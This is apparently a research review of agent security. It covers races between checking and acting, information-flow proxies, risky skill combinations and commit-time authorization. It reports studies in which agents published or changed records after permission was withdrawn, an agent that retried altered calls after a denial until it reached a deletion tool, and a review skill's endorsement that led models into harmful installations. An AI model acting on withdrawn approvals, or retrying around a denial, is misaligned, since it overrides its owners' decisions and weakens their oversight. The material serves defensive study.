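The results don't show how often ordinary browsing goes wrong, because Jiang and colleagues scheduled the changes on their own pages to produce a mismatch. In one of the real cases, the agent has to report the current price of Apple shares, which updates every few seconds while the market is open. An agent that reasons for ten seconds will almost always report an old price, even if it works well otherwise.

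### Checking the page again before acting

To address the problem, Jiang and colleagues add a check just before each action, which they call pre-execution validation. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads the page, the software starts two monitors that are built into the browser. One records changes to elements, text and selected attributes, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements.
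2. Both monitors keep running while the model chooses an action.
3. Immediately before the action, the software looks at what they have recorded.
4. If there are no changes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user.

The check was tested on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, with each of the 14 cases run ten times. A case counted as a failure if any of its ten runs went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model's reasoning took 5 to 15 seconds.

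In the same study, a prompt warning the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model still couldn't see changes that occurred after it had read the page. Validation helps because it adds a new observation after the model has chosen an action.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues estimate how likely a page change is to fall within it. Suppose that planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely, and that the gap lasts *w* seconds, less than *b* − *a*. Then a single change at a given moment falls in the gap with a probability of at most

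*w* / (*b* − *a*)

If planning times are spread evenly between 10 and 15 seconds, a page change in that range has a 2.6% chance of landing in a 0.13-second gap between the check and the action. In a stress test with page changes in that range, the agent failed in two of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and in three of 1,000 when it came at a random time. That rate is low for a single click, but the risk adds up over a long task. If the page changed like this at each of 300 steps, a 0.2% chance of failure per step would give a 45% chance of at least one failure.

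More checks of the same kind would not close the gap, because the page can change after the last check, however late it comes, and the browser's monitors report changes with a slight delay. Dean and Hu note that their result extends beyond files to any system that cannot check something and take hold of it in one atomic operation.

Jiang and colleagues propose two new browser functions. One would briefly freeze the part of the page around the agent's target. The other would let the agent submit an action with a condition, such as that the target's identity and position haven't changed, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition held. Browsers currently offer no general version of either.

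Even these functions would cover only what is in the browser. If an airline's server has raised a fare but the page has not refreshed, the monitors have no change to record. The buyer would be protected from the higher fare only if the order included a maximum price and the server compared it with the fare while accepting the order.

### The cost of stopping for harmless changes

Validation stops the agent when the monitors have recorded any change, even if the action's target is the same, so it tests only the first half of the definition of a race. The monitors don't record cosmetic changes such as a new background color, but a refreshed advertisement at the bottom of a page can still cancel a click at the top.

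Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check causes unnecessary pauses. But they count only how often a race occurred, not how often the protected agent finished its task, so an agent that never clicked anything would also have a failure rate of 0%. On a page with live share prices, the check would cancel nearly every action that took the model ten seconds to choose. Each cancellation gives the user another alert to read.

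Just before a desktop agent clicks, Xu's check takes a new screenshot and compares it with the old one. The check took less than 0.1 seconds and caused no false stops in 30 harmless trials. But Xu set its thresholds on a desktop where little moved except a clock or a blinking cursor. The check also misses any change that doesn't show up in the screenshot.

Su and colleagues tested a version of this check on DynaCU-Bench, a benchmark of continually changing web pages such as live dashboards and games. If the area around the target had changed, the agent had to choose again. With the large model, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3%, mostly because of dashboards and brief notifications. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. The size of the loss is uncertain because results varied by about four percentage points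 between runs, and the plain agent without the check also scored 33.3% when they rebuilt it for a separate comparison.

NightWatch uses a small second model to continuously check the screen for fixed conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent is about to click is still there. Simple rules then decide whether to interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel its action or take the next screenshot. With NightWatch, the success rate on the changing pages rose to 44.2%. When the researchers removed its ability to cancel actions, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

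On the OSWorld desktop tasks, NightWatch cut the share of stale steps from 17.4% to 8.3%. Per task, it cancelled only 0.03 actions and interrupted the model 0.48 times. Su and colleagues attribute most of the gain to NightWatch taking screenshots as soon as the screen has settled instead of after a fixed pause. The agent discarded 2.5 seconds of reasoning per task because of false alarms, compared with 15.0 seconds under the pixel check.

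None of this makes the main model faster. If the screen changes more quickly than the model can reason, each new decision is out of date by the time the model makes it, and starting again repeats the problem.

### Several agents changing the same state

Other agents can also change information after an agent has read it. *Position* (2026), which argues for more attention to such conflicts, gives an example from programming. One agent reads a shared module and starts writing code that uses it, while another agent rewrites the module. The first agent's code may then rely on functions that no longer exist. The longer a model reasons between reading and writing, the more time other agents have to make such changes.

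In the simplest conflict, two agents read version 7 of a document and each prepares an edit. If both save, the second edit may erase the first. The usual fix is to store a version number with the document and accept an edit only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read it. The second agent then gets an error and has to read version 8 before it tries again. The check and action are atomic if the store compares the numbers and saves the edit in one step.

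*S-Bus* (2026) applies this method to agents that share text. In a test with 884,110 writes, none of the targeted corruptions occurred. However, the guarantee covers only reads that the system can observe, which made up 26.1% of all reads in one workload. An agent may have based its edit on something it read earlier that the system did not record.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a harder case on Kubernetes, a system for running software on a group of servers. One agent had to find every service that was running a faulty version of its program and repair it. Another had to set up a small trial copy of a service called geo, using whatever version geo was running. The relevant steps took about eight seconds:

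1. The repair agent listed the services and found three faulty ones, including geo.
2. At 4.5 seconds, the other agent read geo's version, which was still the faulty one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, it created the trial copy with that version.
4. At 8.2 seconds, the repair agent fixed the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version. The agents never changed the same object, so a version check on each object they wrote would have found no conflict.

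Checking again just before acting would have helped only one of the two agents. If the repair agent had listed the services again at 8.2 seconds, it would have found the new copy. Rereading geo's version at 6.1 seconds would not have helped the other agent, because its information was still correct then. The repair that made its action wrong came two seconds later. The repair agent's final check did list the new copy, but the agent treated the copy as outside its task.

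The correctness standard that Lyu and colleagues use is serializability, which means that the result must match what the agents would have produced by running one after another in some order. Databases have two standard ways to ensure this, and both work poorly for agents:

- **Locks** make other agents wait until the first has finished with an item. A database usually holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while its model reasons. In tests on ten workloads designed to cause conflicts, agents blocked one another completely 0.81 times per trial on average. The runs were only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time.
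- **Abort and retry** lets agents work freely and restarts any agent whose information has changed. This throws away all the reasoning since the start. In the same tests it was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It also requires the system to hold changes back until the end, which isn't possible when an agent must apply a change to a live server to see whether it works.

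Letting the agents run without coordination was fast, but only 13% of trials ended correctly. Giving each agent its own area to write in doesn't solve the problem either, because the two Kubernetes agents already wrote to separate objects, and the fault came from what they had read.

CoAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, lets the agents continue and notifies an agent when another one changes something the first has read. The notified agent then decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps, while CoAgent reverses any changes made in the wrong order. On the same workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. It used 15% more tokens, and its correctness was within 5% of that of the one-at-a-time runs.

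The guarantee depends on the model's judgement, because an agent that wrongly dismisses a notification keeps working from old information. In 5% of trials with DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, agents misjudged whether a notification was relevant.

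## How permitted calls combine into an effect nobody approved

Suppose a manager asks an agent to write to the department about this year's pay. The agent has permission to read a confidential salary review, summarise text and send messages to staff. It reads the review, summarises it and sends the summary to the whole department. The rules allow each call, each call does only what its approval record lists, and nothing changes between the checks and the actions. Even so, the agent has disclosed confidential information from the review, and nobody approved that disclosure.

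A check that examines one call at a time has this information:

| Call | Information in the call | Why the rules allow it | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the review | Tool and document name | The agent may read this document | What the agent will do with the text |
| Summarise text | Tool and a block of text | Summarising changes nothing outside the agent | That the text is confidential |
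| Send a message | Recipients and wording | The agent may write to staff | That the wording comes from the review |

The message might say that senior pay rose by 4%. The agent could have taken that figure from the review or from the company's published annual report. A policy should block the message in the first case and allow it in the second, but the recipients and wording are the same in both, so the proof about identical approval records applies here too. To tell the two cases apart, the policy also needs the data's provenance, meaning where the data came from. A system could check the whole task before releasing any effect, as Cordon proposes, but most published methods decide call by call, keeping a history of earlier calls.

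### Why separate permissions do not add up

Permission to read something does not include permission to pass it on. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) therefore call for a separate decision each time data or authority passes to another party. In the salary example, if the summarising tool runs on another company's server, the second call gives that company the text of the review before the agent sends any message.

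*Runaway Reaction* (2026) explains the logic using skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. If everything two skills can do together is safe, each is safe alone, because the combined sequences of actions include its own. But two skills that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. A skill for reading files can't send a message, and a skill for sending messages can't read the salary review. The sequence that discloses the review exists only when an agent has both skills, so a reviewer who examines each one separately can't find it.

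*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Its counterexample needs only three capabilities, two that the agents start with and a third that requires both. In the case of the confidential text, these would be holding the text, being able to send messages, and disclosing the text. A diagram in which each capability leads to the next by itself can't represent this case, because disclosure requires both of the others. The proof shows that combining safe parts doesn't guarantee a safe whole, but it doesn't show how often such combinations are unsafe.

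The problem also arises without confidential data. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Provenance would not help here, because the helpers need a shared count, much like the running totals in the draft of Uchibeke's passport system.

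### A budget of permitted destinations

Information-flow control is an old approach to the provenance problem. *SPA* (2026) explains that the classical version gives each value a security class and lets information flow only where the order of the classes permits. A single scale from public to secret can be too coarse because it has no natural way to express, for example, that a salary review may appear on the manager's screen and in the personnel folder but not in a message.

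Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give each value a budget instead, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP tools. When a tool *t* turns the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy calculates the budget of the output as

B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that the tool's output may have, and the symbol ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common. Suppose the agent combines the salary review with a published pay survey:

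1. The review starts with the budget {manager's screen, personnel folder}.
2. The survey starts with {manager's screen, personnel folder, message to staff}.
3. The summarising tool permits all three destinations in its output.
4. The summary gets the destinations common to all three sets, {manager's screen, personnel folder}.
5. The agent asks to message the staff. That destination isn't in the summary's budget, so the proxy blocks the call.

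The agent can still show the manager the summary. If it had summarised only the survey, the message would have gone through. If it had also used a consultant's report with the budget {manager's screen, message to client}, the manager's screen would be the only permitted destination left, even though each source allows at least two. Real budgets can be more specific, such as by allowing a file only under one folder or a request only to one web address.

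The guarantee follows from the rule because an intersection can remove destinations but never add one. If the proxy allows a call without a special exception, the starting budget of every source that contributed to the call must have included the call's destination.

The language model complicates step 4 because, once the model has read the review, the proxy can't tell which parts of the model's next message depend on it. ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the whole conversation and intersects it with the budget of everything the model reads. This covers even a summary that shares no words with the review, but it also blocks unrelated messages, such as one to the staff about a lunch.

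#### How well it worked

ChainCaps tested its proxy on 82 tasks, 56 with an attack and 26 harmless. Each of five models ran every task three times with the proxy and three times without it. An attack succeeded if restricted data reached a destination outside its budget or helped to authorise an action there. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs without the proxy and 0–4.8% with it (at most 8 of 168 runs). The agents completed all the harmless tasks without the proxy and 96–100% with it.

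The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the 25–68% isn't an estimate of the risk in ordinary office work. The harmless tasks may also make the method look better than it is. The proxy wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of harmless scenarios. Starting a new conversation budget for each task reduced that to 20%.

The quality of the tool descriptions mattered more. Each tool needs a manifest, a file that states which data the tool supplies, where it can send data and what budget its output may have. In a separate test with manifests written by experts, the proxy blocked every attack and every harmless task succeeded. It blocked 90.9% of attacks with manifests written from a checklist. With naive manifests it blocked only 27.3%, and half the harmless tasks failed. These percentages would fit a test with just eleven attacks, so they may be imprecise, but the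 drop is too large to ignore. An organisation with hundreds of tools would have to write a good manifest for each one and keep them all up to date.

### When restrictions only accumulate

Under an intersection rule, an agent that works long enough may read something restrictive and lose most of its permissions. Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it without language models. Most of their experiments used 1,000 artificial tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided among several agents. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

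Connecting agents directly reduced the spread, because data no longer passed through intermediate agents, which would have become restricted too. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive calls to only a few of them. But each extra connection needs monitoring, and in a fully connected system the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Even a layout with exactly the connections a task needed didn't prevent the loss, partly because the simulation has no way to remove a label. The simulation still shows that a better layout reduces the problem but can't replace a controlled way of lifting restrictions.

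Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, design such exceptions. Their labels record who may read the data and how far to trust it. Combining two values keeps only the readers that both allow and the lower of the two trust levels. They prove that once a message fails a check on its recipients or its trust level, no amount of further reading can make it pass. Something other than the model has to intervene:

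- An authority outside the model, such as the head of personnel, approves this exact message without unlocking any others.
- A registered program produces a safer version of the data, for instance by removing individual salaries.
- The agent reads the restricted data in a temporary branch, which can return only an answer in a fixed form. The main conversation then keeps its permissions.

The branch can return only answers in the permitted form, but those answers can still be false. Hostile text could cause the branch to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed 64.2–91% of the useful work. These completion figures are lower than those for ChainCaps, but the tasks differ, so they don't show that APPA's method is worse.

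APPA also deals with tools that read and send data in a single call, such as one that fetches the salary review and emails it. Checking the conversation before the call finds nothing confidential, because the agent hasn't read the review yet, and checking afterwards is too late to stop the email. APPA therefore adds the restrictions it expects the data to carry before it decides whether to allow the call. It bases those restrictions on the tool's declaration, so they too can be wrong.

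### Combining the tools' policies before work begins

Another approach is to decide, before an agent starts, which tools it may use together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes DSCC, a Microsoft system. Each tool has a policy that states, among other things, the most sensitive data it handles, whether it sends data outside the organisation and which networks it may run on. DSCC combines the policies of a set of tools by keeping the strictest value for each setting. If the combined policy is contradictory or would let sensitive data leave the organisation, the session doesn't start.

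DSCC combines the policies of the whole set of tools, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run on networks A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Every pair shares a permitted network, but no network is permitted for all three.

In the salary example, DSCC would block a tool for confidential documents and a tool for outside email from working in the same session, even if the agent planned to read only the canteen menu, because at this stage it checks the tools and not the data. In its default mode, DSCC also requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the set handles. A looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send it outside.

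Schneider and colleagues applied the rules to a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode blocked 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of groups of three, while the looser mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures measure strictness, not how many attacks the system stops, and they depend on how the catalogue classifies its tools. Both modes blocked the email policy from being combined with any other, so an agent could send email only if it used no other kind of tool. This restriction prevents the problem but leaves the agent unable to do much useful work.

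During a session, a second phase looks up the sensitivity of each document or record as the agent opens it. DSCC records the highest level reached so far and ends the session if the agent then tries to send data outside. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with three scenarios but report no trials with working agents. In the harmless scenario, an agent reads public documents, queries a database and posts a summary to Slack. With both phases switched on, this session would apparently never begin, because the catalogue classes the file reader and the database tool as Confidential and the first phase rejects any set of tools that combines such tools with an outbound one.

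Schneider and colleagues argue that the strictness is justified because people can correct an overly cautious policy later but can't take back a disclosure. That's a good reason to prefer overly cautious mistakes, but it gets weaker as they become more common, because people whose work keeps stopping will ask for broader permissions.

### Matching the data itself

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) tracks provenance by comparing text. When the agent reads a file or receives a tool result, AGATE stores digital fingerprints of 12-character fragments. Before a call that would send data across a protected boundary, it checks the outgoing text against those fingerprints. It blocks the call if it finds a match and the policy forbids sending data from that source to that destination.

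AGATE checks authority separately. An approval applies only to the exact arguments the user accepted, in the same session, and is limited by default to 30 minutes and three uses. It must come from the operator's settings or the agent software's own approval prompt, so text in a document saying that the user has already agreed does not count as approval.

If the agent pastes a table from the salary review into its message, AGATE can find the match. But it can miss a summary, which may contain none of the review's 12-character fragments. ChainCaps is stronger here because it restricts the whole conversation, but AGATE's narrower check would allow the message about lunch. The AGATE paper reports a related failure in a test with a simulated mailbox. After AGATE denied a call, the agent changed the arguments, and a later call reached the deletion tool.

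Text matching also stops legitimate work, because many office tasks consist of copying material from one file to another. Six of eleven harmless file tasks triggered at least one denial. Of the eight denials, five came from legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusion between file names, and one followed the configured rule correctly. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result.

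They also assembled 153 records of attempted attack chains, including refused ones, so this figure is not a count of attacks that AGATE stopped. The closest they came to testing blocking was a comparison on twelve business tasks. The targeted type of call occurred in all twelve tasks on a platform where AGATE only recorded events, and in two on a platform where it could block them. One of those two calls was legitimate. The platforms were different agent programs, so AGATE may not account for the whole difference.

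### Whether models carry out the combinations

A dangerous combination of abilities does harm only if the agent uses it. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often such combinations occur and whether agents use them. Of the 1,520 skills they collected from ClawHub, a public registry, 651 passed their automatic check individually. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, 22.25% had a forbidden combination of abilities, most often reading files and sending data over the network.

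Most of those flags were false alarms. The automatic check looks for words and code patterns, so it can count a mention of a website as network access. A human reviewed 200 flagged cases with the help of two models, and the results implied that about 18% of all flags were real risks, or about 4% of all pairs under a further assumption. The estimate depends on one reviewer, who could see the models' answers first.

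The researchers then explicitly asked models to download a program and run it, with a flagged pair of skills installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine runs of one test, Opus 4.7 usually issued only the download, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. To test whether the skills made a difference, the researchers gave the same request to six models from other companies. These models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair and in 11 with the flagged pair. Compliance therefore depended on the request and the model, and the flagged pair did not increase it.

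This is good evidence against assuming that every flagged pair will lead to an attack. But the control gave the models no tools and recorded what they wrote, and the request spelled out the whole harmful action, so it couldn't test whether a model given an innocent-sounding task would combine two skills on its own.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It simulated 150 cases in which one skill could find something and another could act on it. The instructions were neutral and did not tell the agent to form a harmful chain. Across nine models, the harmful combination occurred in 33.6% of trials on average, compared with almost none when the agent had only one of the skills. Much of that difference follows from the study's definition, because a trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on a target that the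 first had found. The 33.6% is still informative, but rates varied from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Xie and colleagues also found combinations in which one skill's output leads the model to do something with another skill. Across five models, agents carried out a harmful installation in 1.1% of trials without a prior endorsement and in 83.9% after a review skill had endorsed it. Tracking confidential data would not necessarily catch this, since the endorsement isn't secret. A better safeguard is to distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to make it, as Zhou and Zhang do. AGATE applies a version of this distinction by ignoring claims of approval in documents.

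### Flows and effects outside the monitor's reach

All these monitors depend on information that someone else supplies. ChainCaps can track data only while it passes through the proxy. Most of its remaining failures involved data that moved between programs inside a shell command, or instructions that the agent saved in a script and ran later. Preventing these failures requires a control closer to the operating system.

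A wrong tool description causes a failure that is harder to notice, because the monitor works as designed. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an effect contract that lists the data the tool may read, where it may send data and what it may change. The monitor blocks permitted work if the contract lists too much and misses disclosures if it lists too little. A contract can also become outdated, for example if the maker of the summarising tool starts sending text to an outside service for processing. The tool's name and arguments would stay the same, so the agent's calls would not show the change.

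Mathematical proof doesn't remove this dependence. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core has been proved correct by computer, but the monitor still relies on each tool performing only its declared effects. *SPA* notes a similar drawback of detailed policies for individual tools. They can express restrictions that a simple scale cannot, but the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

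Restrictions can also be lost before they reach the service that carries out the action. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. But the software then issues a credential that grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to someone else, because it never received the restriction on recipients.

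## Checking permission at the moment the effect takes place

Santos-Grueiro proposed commit-time authorization in July 2026 and revised the proposal that November. It would give a service, such as the mail service that never received the restriction on recipients, enough information to check permission itself. The service checks that someone currently permits exactly the change it is about to make. The check and the change form one atomic step, so nobody can withdraw permission in between.

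The service looks for a justification, a set of signed statements that all support one approval. It can have five parts:

- a live grant, meaning a permission for one stated effect that its owner has not withdrawn;
- current premises, the facts on which the approval relied, such as the version of a document;
- finished prerequisites, such as a review or a test run;
- a match between the approved effect and the exact effect about to take place;
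- an eligible path, meaning that nobody has cancelled the run or branch of work that is making the request.

A written policy sets which parts each kind of effect needs, and the grant and the match are always required. For the old logs, the grant could name the 412 files, the premise could be a digital fingerprint of the folder's contents, and the prerequisite could be a completed backup. If a colleague saved another file in the folder before the deletion, the fingerprint would no longer match and the file system would refuse to delete the logs.

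### Two approvals that do not add up to one

All the parts must come from the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a change to a ticket, a record that gets a new version number after each edit. Approval 3 permits the change based on version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. Approval 4 permits the same change based on version 8, but the approval's owner withdraws it.

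| | Is the approval still live? | Is the ticket still at the version it relied on? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A program that checks each item separately finds a live grant from approval 3 and a premise from approval 4 that matches the current ticket. Both checks pass, so the program makes the change, although no live approval covers the ticket in its present form.

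Let G(*J*) mean that justification *J* has a live grant, and P(*J*) that its premises are current. The faulty program tests

(G(*J*) for some *J*) and (P(*J*) for some *J*)

The correct test is

(G(*J*) and P(*J*)) for some *J*

CommitGate, the program that Santos-Grueiro built to apply this rule, gives each justification an identifier that all its signed statements must include. It checks the available justifications in order and selects the first in which every part passes. If approval 4 were still live, its own justification would pass and the outdated approval 3 would do no harm. A computer-checked proof shows that every justification CommitGate accepts has a live grant based on the current version, provided that the signing services are honest, identifiers are unique and the policy requires a premise.

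Mixed justifications appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so there is no evidence that they have caused problems in a real product. Another published design, CONTINUITY, has a related gap. It rechecks that nobody has withdrawn a permit but doesn't compare the ticket's version, so approval 3 alone is enough to change version 8.

CommitGate's answer is provisional because the approval can change a moment later. The service therefore either repeats the selection while holding a lock on the data or uses a conditional write that fails if the data has changed. The earlier check mainly saves effort by rejecting requests that would fail anyway and identifying missing evidence.

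### Approvals that did not match what ran

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults that vendors have since fixed in the code editor Cursor, the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product ran something the approval did not cover, such as the same program with other arguments or the same command on another machine. In the other five, the product still relied on an approval after a script, a program's location, a link, a configuration entry or a policy had changed. The vendors classified four of these five as check-to-use races.

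Repeating the original check just before the action would therefore not have fixed most of these faults. For example, an approval that records only a program's name still matches when the arguments are different. In seven of the 17 cases, the vendor changed the approval to record more detail or to show more to the person approving it. Most of the fixes check one fact when the action runs, whereas commit-time authorization would express all the fixes through the same five parts.

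The advisories don't show how common such faults are. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro included only cases with a named approval, a lasting effect and a fixed version, and left out four cases that could be interpreted differently.

Software packages for building agents differ in what they check after an approval. LangChain says its approval component pauses a tool call, saves the state of the run and resumes when a person approves, edits or rejects the call. According to Santos-Grueiro, version 1.4.4 matches the person's decisions to the waiting calls by order and does not reread the approval policy or the outside data when it resumes. The coding agent OpenHands runs all waiting actions after one confirmation, also without rereading the policy or data. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision again using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which protects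 against changed arguments but not against a changed ticket.

In 23 test runs with LangChain, the owner changed the approval or the data while a call was waiting. LangChain applied all 28 affected writes, and the version with CommitGate refused all 28. The models could not notice the change, because LangChain ran the approved call before giving them another turn.

One failure occurred without any outside change to the ticket. Each of the five models in the study put two edits to the same ticket in one message, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first edit created version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval, but LangChain applied it anyway. Whether that does harm depends on the edits. A policy that ties approval to the whole ticket would refuse the second edit even if the two were unrelated.

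*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports an audit of ten such packages. The audit could test eight approval mechanisms for whether the call stayed fixed after approval. Three kept it fixed, and a fourth kept it fixed unless someone could write to its stored data. In the other four, another part of the program or whoever resumed the run could change what ran. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state made a used approval valid again. These results are for the packages' default approval functions, and careful developers can close several of these gaps themselves.

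### What agents do after an approval is withdrawn

An agent could notice that its approval has ended and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 small tasks in which an agent reads a record, prepares a change and writes it. The instructions permitted the write only while the approval and its conditions held. After the first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorized.

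| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of its runs under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless work.

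The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so they understood the rule. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice occurred because it issued the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

Some of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent could not have discovered that the grant had been withdrawn. But in 14 of the 36 cases, its ordinary reading tools could have revealed the withdrawal. GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 of those 14 cases, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13. Each task ran only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

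A warning does not guarantee a good decision either. In a separate test, the software explicitly warned each model that a required fact was no longer valid, and the model had to commit or abort. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 such cases. GPT committed in only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless cases, often requesting another check that the test did not allow.

#### Full marks for an unauthorized change

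Tests of agents can hide this problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench (changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order) and added a permission that the account's owner could withdraw. When the owner withdrew permission just before the first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each completed all three tasks anyway, and Qwen completed one. The benchmark's scoring program gave all 13 completed runs full credit because it checks only the final database. An unauthorized cancellation leaves the database in the same state as an authorized one.

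In a longer test, agents running on OpenHands fixed old bugs in a Python library, tested the code and published it. The release owner withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. In 12 runs with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the publishing service checked only the state of the code repository. In all 12, the agent published without permission, and the published code passed its tests.

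When the service also checked the grant, none of the 12 runs without a valid approval reached production, while all 12 runs with one did. After the refusal, the agents published to a separate staging area in 11 runs and stopped in one. The release instructions named staging as the alternative, and the agents had a separate grant for it, so a refusal did not have to end the task. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs show little about the check.

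### Why checking again is not enough

The service that holds the data often doesn't hold the approvals. Santos-Grueiro put the ticket and its approval in two separate services and compared several defences. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed. "Late withdrawal" in the table means the owner withdrew the approval after a check had passed but before the ticket service made the change.

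| Case | Version check | Recheck by the client | CommitGate with a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval still live | Change made | Change made | Change made |
| Early withdrawal | Unauthorized change | Refused | Refused |
| Late withdrawal | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change | Refused |
| Another live approval covers the change | Change made | Change made | Change made |

The version check is atomic, but it covers only the ticket's version. The ticket is still at version 7, so the ticket service accepts the write whether or not the approval is live. The client (the program sending the request) can also reread the approval before sending. This catches an early withdrawal, but the approval can still be withdrawn between the rereading and the write. Another defence rechecked both services later, but not atomically, and failed in the same way.

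CommitGate closes the gap with a reservation, a short-lived permission that the ticket service can check by itself:

1. CommitGate selects a complete justification for the change.
2. The approval service checks it again and issues a reservation that names the grant, the exact change, the ticket's version and an expiry time. It also contains a number that is valid only once.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation, marks it as used and makes the change in one atomic step.

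In the late-withdrawal case, the owner withdrew the approval before step 2, so the approval service refused to issue a reservation. If the owner withdraws the approval after step 2, the ticket service can still make the change until the reservation expires. If reservations last *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, a change can follow its reservation by at most

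*τ* + 2*ε*

With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. The table shows better results than this because all its withdrawals came before the reservation. The method lets the operator set the length of a gap that was previously uncontrolled. For withdrawals to take effect immediately, the ticket service would have to check with the approval service as part of the write, or there would have to be a way to cancel reservations.

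The same idea can enforce a shared limit. Zhou and Zhang propose that a helper reserve an item before buying it, so that the two purchasing helpers don't buy one each. If the system checks the remaining quantity and reduces it in one atomic step, only one helper can succeed. They also point out that withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Only the service processing the request can still stop it.

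*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar system, EffectMatch, in which an approval becomes a right to carry out one effect once. A change to the target, the value or the relevant state cancels the right. The system marks the right as used before the work starts, so a crash cannot make it available again, although the user may then have to approve again an action that never took place. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that logs relevant changes and cancels any approval that depended on the old facts. In a scripted test with 42 cases, it found 15 approvals that had become invalid. It held back 14 of the actions, but the other had already taken effect and needed a compensating action. The system makes its final check when the request leaves the agent's software, before the commit point.

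### The cost and the limits

On average, CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a direct check of the same policy, out of a total of about 50 milliseconds for the two services. Connecting it to LangChain took 187 lines of code.

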